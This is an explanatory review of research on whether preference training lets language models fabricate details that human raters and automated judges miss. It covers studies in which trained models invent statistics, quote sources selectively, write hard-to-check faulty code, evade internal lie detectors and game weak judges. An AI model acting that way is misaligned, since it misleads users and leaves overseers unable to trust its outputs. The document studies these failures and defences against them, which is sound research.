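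Even perfect raters would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5%, because the checker made roughly 125 of its 236 errors on sentences where it was confident, and nobody reviewed those. When raters see only the doubtful cases, any fabrications that the checker confidently accepts remain in the text.

Assistance may also change how well people judge without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a 2025 study, had 67 people judge news items over a month. Discussing an item with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The sample is small, and the fall may reflect a drift toward answering "fake", as in the fatigue study, rather than a loss of skill. A decline is not inevitable, since the unassisted accuracy of DeepMind's raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last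 rounds.

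## How training on human approval changes what raters catch

A rater's hit rate can change even when the rater stays the same, because training changes the errors a model makes. Preference training discourages errors that raters notice, but rewards errors they miss as if they were correct. A hit rate measured on one model may therefore overestimate the share of errors the same raters would catch in a later model trained on their judgments.

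Suppose a model produces 100 fabrications, half obvious and half subtle, and raters catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If a round of training removes the same share of each kind that raters catch, 50 fabrications remain, 10 obvious and 40 subtle. The same raters catch 32% of these. After a second round, 34 remain and raters catch 24%.

If the raters flag 10% of supported answers throughout, d' falls from 1.28 to 0.81 and then to 0.56, while c rises from 0.64 to 0.87 and then to 1.00. c rises even though the raters still flag at the same level of evidence, because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the two curves, and the fabricated curve has moved toward the supported one.

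In this example the model also improves, since it fabricates a third as often. The outcome is worse if the model can't replace a rejected fabrication with a supported answer. It may then produce a different fabrication, so the total number stays the same but a larger share of them are subtle.

Automated judges face the same problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a model judge told to reason step by step about an answer it was shown still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. If the judge solves the task first, it can compare the answer with its own. But when its own answer is wrong, selecting outputs by the judge's score favors those that repeat the mistake, and they receive high scores.

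### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test the effect on people. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained each model on example answers, then with reinforcement learning, and compared its outputs before and after the second step.

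The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question. The general one was trained on votes from ChatBotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

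Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers, and 10 computing or electronics students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment in the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, they earned $9 for a fully confident judgment that was correct and $1 for one that was wrong. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. An output counted as approved only if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

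| Task and reward | Approval | Correctness | Evaluation errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the outputs more often, although the models had become no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate, but this report calls these errors misses. They calculated the rate only for questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

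Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

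### Lower sensitivity or a shifted criterion

Wen and colleagues don't report how often evaluators rejected correct answers, but their other figures allow an estimate. Every evaluation error is either an accepted wrong answer or a rejected correct one. Under the general reward, errors rose by 7.4 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so the share of accepted wrong answers minus the share of rejected correct ones rose by 11.2 points. Together, these changes imply that accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers and rejected correct ones fell by 1.9. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would also have accepted many more correct answers.

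Estimating d' also requires the share of answers that were correct. The table below assumes 50% for reading and 35% for programming, both before and after training. These values are close to those in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The ranges reflect two ways of estimating the results after training, from the published rates of accepting wrong answers and from the changes in approval.

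| Task and reward | Correct answers rejected, before | Correct answers rejected, after | The same, if only the criterion had moved | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 45% | 52–54% | 23% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reading, general | 35% | 26–33% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 34% | 35–42% | 19% | 0.9 | 0.3–0.4 |

Most of the change is a loss of sensitivity. A shift in the criterion large enough to explain the extra misses would have roughly halved the rejections of correct answers in all three cases, and no drop near that size occurred. The reading results can also be checked by estimating only the share of correct answers. When half the answers are correct, guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and evaluators of the trained reading models had error rates of 48.2% and 58.5%. A negative d' means that evaluators rejected correct answers more often than wrong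 ones, though with only 250 questions some of this could be chance.

The bias toward accepting answers, measured by c, also grew. Under the general reward, c rose from about 0.15 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and in the other two cases it rose by at most 0.3. At least part of this rise is the side effect described in the opening example, where c rises because wrong answers come to resemble correct ones while the rater's threshold stays the same.

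The published figures pool all evaluators, so the typical person's d' could be higher than these estimates. Wen and colleagues break down confidence only for wrong outputs, so the widths of the two curves can't be compared. Their breakdown shows that evaluators were more confident in their misses after training. They more often accepted wrong reading answers with 100% confidence, while those who accepted wrong programs mostly did so with 75% confidence.

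### What got past the evaluators

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers. Evaluators often found the earlier version's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical but the trained version's convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. It argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Any remaining reasoning errors were harder to see.

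The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators usually looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Selection for approval would produce these changes, since the faults that became rarer were the ones evaluators knew how to find.

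An automatic detector based on a model's internal activity also did little better than guessing at identifying the trained model's faulty programs. In earlier research, a similar method had identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993.

Wen and colleagues then trained models with correctness as the reward and had people evaluate outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the original rewards. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the original reward was flawed. In the reading task, however, the new reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument. The arguments were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted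 as a rejection. The low rate of accepted wrong answers may therefore be due as much to poor arguments as to an accurate reward.

### Models that could not have known the answer

Chandna and colleagues examined the experiment's code and found serious problems in the reading task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained received only the first 480 or so tokens of each passage, while the full passages averaged 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

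A model in that position can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If the original model did the same, that would help explain why d' fell almost to zero, because an argument written for the same letter every time carries no information about whether that letter is correct. This would be only a partial explanation, because the model already chose one letter 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

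Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounts for most of the improvement.

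The critique doesn't overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long text either. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model in training. The experiment is best read as showing what selecting for human approval does when a model has little chance of being right, and its figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary preference training.

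A better-informed model could become harder to check even as raters accept fewer wrong answers overall. If the share of wrong answers that raters missed had risen from 46.7% to 70.2% in the corrected rerun too, accepted wrong answers would still have fallen from about 24% to 20% of all answers, because wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total.

This criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read for reasons unrelated to hiding errors. The reward also only imitated human testing. Both tasks used small models that are now about three years old and gave evaluators little time. The evaluators judged whether a whole output was correct and did not have to identify a fabricated detail.

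### Whether models become indifferent to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that deals more directly with fabricated details. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. The model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. Depending on the case, the model's product data showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that the item lacked it, or did not mention it. The customer could see only the price.

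Before RLHF, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 told a customer that an item had a feature in 87.5% of cases where it did, 20.9% of cases where the data did not mention the feature, and 11.8% of cases where the item lacked it. After training for immediate user satisfaction, these figures rose to 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%. Claims about features the data did not mention are fabricated details in the strict sense, and they became four times as common.

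Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became largely indifferent to the truth. The association between the facts and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that it had mainly become less likely to report the facts, rather than more confused about them.

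"Largely indifferent" is somewhat too strong, however. If the model is treated as a detector of whether the feature is present, its d' fell from about 2.3 to 1.5 but stayed above zero, so its claims still depended on the facts. Its response bias changed more, from neutral to strongly favoring the claim that the feature was present. Customers also had no way to check the claim, so their immediate satisfaction could not depend on whether it was true. Training on ratings from people who could consult a source would reward accuracy more.

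Persuasive habits learned from simulated feedback can carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained a model on feedback from a simulated audience, then asked real participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's text over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This comparison measured persuasion, not accuracy, but it supports a step Wen and colleagues' argument needs, that a model trained to please simulated raters can also please real ones.

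Released products also provide some evidence. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training toward such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Chandna and colleagues add that the known failures in released products came from optimising for feedback from users, who may judge differently from hired raters. Invented dates that became common through the same kind of training would probably take longer to notice, because users can recognise flattery without looking anything up.

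## Does rater sensitivity limit how honest preference training can make a model?

If preference training rewards whatever raters approve, it seems that a model can become no more honest than its raters can verify. This argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fabricated detail affects the training signal only through raters' choices.
2. Raters miss some fabricated details.
3. Training moves the model toward whatever the signal rewards.
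4. Training therefore does not penalise the fabrications that raters miss, so the model goes on producing them.

The second premise is hard to dispute. In experiments, lay readers, scientists and physicians all missed errors, and search results and AI assistance reduced the misses but didn't eliminate them. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. A rater who catches one fabrication in five still provides some training signal against fabricating, and developers collect many thousands of judgments. The effect of training also depends heavily on which responses raters prefer when they don't notice a fabrication.

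### Random mistakes

Suppose raters compare an honest answer with a version that adds one fabricated detail. If the honest answer wins more than half of these comparisons, a reward model with enough data will learn to score it higher. With n comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5 ÷ √n. A win rate of p is therefore two standard errors above one half after about

n = 1 ÷ (p − 0.5)²

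comparisons. At a win rate of 77.2%, 13 or 14 comparisons are enough. At 55.2%, it takes about 370.

If random mistakes reverse a share e of the choices, the win rate changes from p to 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). This narrows the margin but doesn't reverse it as long as e is below one half. The number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)², which is about 6 when mistakes reverse 30% of choices, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

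Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong preference choices by training small models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They treated a larger model's scores as the truth about which answer was better, then corrupted the resulting choices to varying degrees. Even when 45% of the choices were wrong, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than half the time. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The growing need for data as noise rises would explain such a steep decline.

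However, all three kinds of noise in this experiment left the better answer more likely to win each comparison. The results show that preference training tolerates random mistakes, but they do not show that it tolerates mistakes that consistently favour the worse answer.

Mistakes in real preference data are probably less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates of 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two widely used datasets, but under 4% in HelpSteer. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Error rates may well be among the highest on obscure questions, where a model is likely to invent a date and a rater is unlikely to know the right one.

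### How a preference for detail sets a limit

A limit appears when raters who miss a fabrication prefer the answer that contains it. This is plausible, because an invented date or quotation makes an answer more specific, and people tend to trust longer explanations and answers with more citations. Suppose the honest answer wins 90% of the time when raters notice the fabrication, but only 40% of the time when they don't. If they notice it in a share q of comparisons, the honest answer's overall win rate is

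0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q.

This is above one half only if raters notice more than 20% of the fabrications.

More generally, the threshold is (0.5 − u) ÷ (w − u), where w is the honest answer's win rate when raters notice the fabrication and u is its win rate when they don't. If the extra detail had no appeal, u would be 50% and the threshold would be 0, so any detection would be enough. If the detail were more appealing and u fell to 30%, with w at 90%, raters would have to notice a third of the fabrications.

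The hypothetical rater who searched for one fabricated claim caught it 75% of the time in an answer with one claim, 30% of the time with 10 claims and 17% of the time with 30. The honest answer would therefore win about 77%, 55% and 49% of comparisons, so with 30 claims training favours the fabrication. Collecting more data would only make the reward model learn the wrong preference more reliably. After about 6,100 comparisons, the honest answer's win rate would be two standard errors below one half. A small improvement in detection would help more, since raising the rater's d' per claim from 1.5 to 1.6 would bring the catch rate with 30 claims just above 20%, the level at which the honest answer wins half of comparisons.

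A statistical correction for noise helps only if its model of the noise is correct. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves that developers can recover an unbiased reward from noisy choices under a suitable model of the noise. But if they assumed that 30% of the choices had been reversed at random, they would adjust the honest answer's win rate from 48.7% to 46.8%, further in the wrong direction. To correct it properly, they would need to know how often raters miss fabrications and how appealing the missed ones are, and measuring either requires an answer key.

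The 90% and 40% in the example are only illustrative. The catch rates are for raters who judge single answers, and raters who compare two might notice more or less. The example also assumes that raters either notice a fabrication or miss it entirely, and that a fabrication is equally appealing in short and long answers. It leaves out false alarms. If raters also react to false alarms in both answers, and an answer that alone arouses suspicion wins 10% of the time, the three win rates become 68%, 54% and 49%, which barely changes the conclusion.

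A high average win rate for honest answers can hide raters' failure to favour them over one kind of fabrication. With the earlier catch rates of 80% for obvious fabrications and 20% for subtle ones, honest answers win 80% and 50% of comparisons respectively. The average might be 65%, but a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds will penalise only the obvious ones.

### Reward models that favour false answers

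Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, provides evidence that such a bias survives in reward models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula will favour agreement. If the formula fits raters' choices and data are unlimited, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting answers exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are above zero.

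Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons, so a few large wins for the honest answer can outweigh many narrow losses. Suppose raters in the example above always notice some of the fabrications and never notice the others. The average score then favours honesty once they notice 16% of fabrications, rather than 20%, but the fabrications they never notice still score higher than the honest answer.

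Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others as the number of answers grew.

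Reward models score false answers above true ones often enough to matter, and selecting for high scores makes those false answers more common. The experiment doesn't show that raters caused the bias, because it used reward models that were already trained and collected no human choices. Some of the models may have lacked the knowledge to identify the right answer.

### How closely training follows the signal

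The third premise is a matter of degree, because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Ideal training of this kind multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of training. If honest answers score g higher than fabricated ones, training multiplies the odds of a fabricated answer by e^(−βg). The table applies this to the example, starting from a model that fabricates in 20% of its answers.

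| Claims per answer | Fabrications noticed | Honest answer wins | Score gap | Fabricated after light training (β = 1) | Fabricated after heavy training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 77% | 1.22 | 7% | almost none |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 0.21 | 17% | 3% |
| 30 | 17% | 49% | −0.05 | 21% | 29% |

With light training, the slight bias against honest answers with 30 claims does hardly any harm. Heavy training amplifies the signal, nearly eliminating fabrications that raters notice often enough and making the others more common. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model protects against this increase, but it also preserves most of that model's fabrication.

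### Learning from the fabrications that raters catch

The calculation treats each kind of fabrication separately, but a model might generalize from one kind to another. If raters reject invented dates in subjects they know, the model might learn to state only what it has grounds for, even in subjects where no rater would notice an invention. Models have some of the information this requires. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people could. But a model might instead learn to avoid only the fabrications that raters notice, which earns more reward if raters find the unnoticed ones appealing.

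Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both honesty and evasion in one set of experiments, described in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They compiled about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A detector that read a model's internal activity flagged some of the lies, and a simulated rater then chose between the two answers. The rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that it preferred a detected lie 5% of the time, though their scoring rule implies 12%.

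With the scoring rule's figures, the threshold formula predicts that truthful answers will score higher overall once the detector catches about 38% of lies. A much higher rate was needed when the model wrote its own answers during training and received a score for each, as in the usual form of RLHF. If the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The model could try many different lies and learn which ones went undetected, so the detector's catch rate on the original lies overstated how well it protected against deception.

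At higher catch rates, the model became mostly honest even though lying undetected would still have earned more. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model did not learn from the few undetected lies in its data, and instead generalised from the lies the detector caught to those it missed. This generalisation may become less common as reward models improve, because a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same catch rate.

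The training method also mattered. When the model learned only from recorded pairs of answers, without trying out its own, fewer than 25% of its answers were deceptive at realistic catch rates. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept the model honest at a catch rate of about 70%, but the starting model had already received honesty training.

A model trained against a detector with a 57% catch rate lied in 93% of its answers, and those lies almost always scored below the detector's threshold. But many of them scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms.

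These results may not carry over to ordinary fabrications, because the raters were simulated and the correct information was always in the prompt. When a model invents a date because it doesn't know the real one, its internal activity may show fewer signs of the fabrication.

### What raters cannot see

Raters' choices sometimes contain no information to generalise from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model does. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages, so a rater who sees a clean log has to guess whether the assistant skipped a step or concealed a failure.

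"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that standard preference training, even with unlimited comparisons, favours the behaviour that raters believe is best. If this differs from the behaviour that is truly best, the model must show at least one of two faults relative to that best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the model looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it performs worse so that raters underestimate it less, for example by producing long logs that nobody wants to read.

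When raters cannot open citations, training can reward fabricated ones or discourage genuine ones. Suppose a genuine citation is worth 1 to the rater and a fabricated one −3. A rater who assumes that 90% of citations are genuine will value each at 0.6 on average, so training will reward citations even if the model invents every one. If the rater assumes that only 70% are genuine, the average falls to −0.2 and training will discourage all citations, including genuine ones. Making raters more suspicious can therefore replace the first problem with the second, but it doesn't help them tell genuine citations from fabricated ones.

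Developers could try to interpret raters' choices in light of what the raters could see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where standard training had failed, and in three of them, modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour. But they also proved that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model of those beliefs. If genuine and fabricated citations always look identical, developers can learn from the choices only what raters think of the mixture. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using large AI models to help represent raters' beliefs. This would make the approach more practical but would not supply evidence missing from the choices.

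### Training signals that bypass raters

The most effective reply to the argument is to reject its first premise. Developers don't have to rely only on raters' choices, and for questions with known answers they can reward accuracy directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting that it didn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. As with the paid film questions, a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, so answering is worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right. Scoring wrong answers at −3 would raise this threshold to 75%.

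The researchers compared this reward with a simpler one that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and with an RLHF baseline. The table gives average results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on four sets of questions.

| Training | Wrong, without documents | Correct, without documents | Wrong, with documents | Correct, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
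| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Correct-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Neutral reward for "I don't know" | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

The neutral reward for admitting ignorance reduced wrong answers by more than half. The model had trained on only one of the four sets, so the behavior carried over to unfamiliar questions. The model also admitted ignorance selectively, declining to answer 84.5% of the time on a difficult subset where almost no method found the right answer. Some other methods gave wrong answers on that subset nearly every time.

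With documents, however, the neutral reward produced fewer correct answers than the correct-or-wrong reward (44.4% compared with 52.2%). *KARL* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, notes that rewards of this kind can make models refuse too often. Adjusting the reward changes how readily a model answers, much as a rater's criterion changes how readily they flag a detail as fabricated. On one set of questions, raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% but raised the share of questions the model declined from 24.0% to 33.7%.

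This method needs questions with known answers, usually short ones. For a biography with dozens of claims, developers can use an automated checker that looks up each claim. Suppose a checker flags 80% of fabricated claims and 5% of supported ones, and fewer flags earn a higher reward. If two answers each have 30 claims and one answer contains a single fabrication, the honest answer will have fewer flags 67% of the time, counting half of the ties. The comparable rate for human raters in the example was 49%. The checker wrongly flags an average of 1.5 claims per honest answer, but it makes about as many of these mistakes on the other answer, and livelier details don't raise the reward.

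A checker finds little evidence about claims that no accessible record confirms or contradicts. An alternative is to base the reward on the model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this with probes, which are small classifiers that read that activity. It reports that this training reduced hallucinations without an external evaluator for each answer. The reward does not depend on what raters notice, but the experiments by Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model could also learn to evade a weak probe.

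### Rewards for admitting errors

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its own faults. In OpenAI's method, the model answers a request, then writes a separate "confession" about whether the answer met its requirements. *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

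Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a weak judge can support this kind of training because it is easier to check an admitted fault than to find a hidden one. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions about those failures rose to nearly 100%.

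After training on other tasks, the model more often confessed outright that its misbehaviour had broken a requirement, where it had previously expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, so it was not simply confessing more to everything. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of cases.

Confessions are less promising for many fabricated details. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to fail when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. If a model has mistakenly learned that a judge took office in 2009, its confession would not flag the date as false. Confessions also report faults without preventing them, although a developer could use them to decide which claims raters should check.

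As of January 2026, OpenAI had not yet tested confessions at the larger scale that Barak and colleagues hoped for. The confession judge doesn't need the correct answers, so OpenAI could add the method to all of its production training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, Anthropic instead explicitly permits the model to cheat in some training tasks, so that cheating there doesn't teach it to misbehave more widely.

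### Errors made by automated judges

Replacing raters with automated judges moves the problem to the judges, which have their own sensitivity and criterion. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. In their model, wrong answers eventually die out if the judge's hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, and take over if it is lower. A judge with a difference of 0.5 between the two rates needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Raters A and B from the earlier example both have a difference of 0.3, so either could in theory guide training to the right result, but more slowly than a perfect judge.

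Rad and colleagues confirmed the boundary at zero by training a small model to write Python programs while adding random errors to the verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for errors. When the rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing programs both rose from 5% to 40%, the best average test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.851. With both rates at 50%, which made the verdicts random, the score was 0.781. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

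Automated checkers also make systematic mistakes, and averages can hide these as they do with human raters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that naturally let some faulty programs pass. In three families of models, training did not increase the overall share of such errors. But in one training run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable group of tasks. A claim checker could similarly be reliable overall and still accept most invented page numbers.

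Persuasive text can mislead automated judges too. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when shown the reasoning behind them, while stronger judges were more selective and sometimes became more accurate. A weak judge may therefore reward the same convincing but false arguments that misled the human evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

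A single quality score may not show which kind of weakness a judge has. In Cacioli's tests, a standard calibration score ranked Llama 3 ahead of Mistral, but Mistral's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (d_a of 1.97 versus 1.39). That lead was much smaller when the data were grouped another way, and the tests measured models' confidence in their own answers, which is not the same as judging another model's. Still, a developer choosing a judge would need both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, preferably for each kind of fabrication.

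Those rates can change during training, as they did for OpenAI's word-counting judge. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labelling. For fabricated details, experts could do this by regularly checking a random sample of claims from the newest version of the model, including claims the automated judge confidently accepted.
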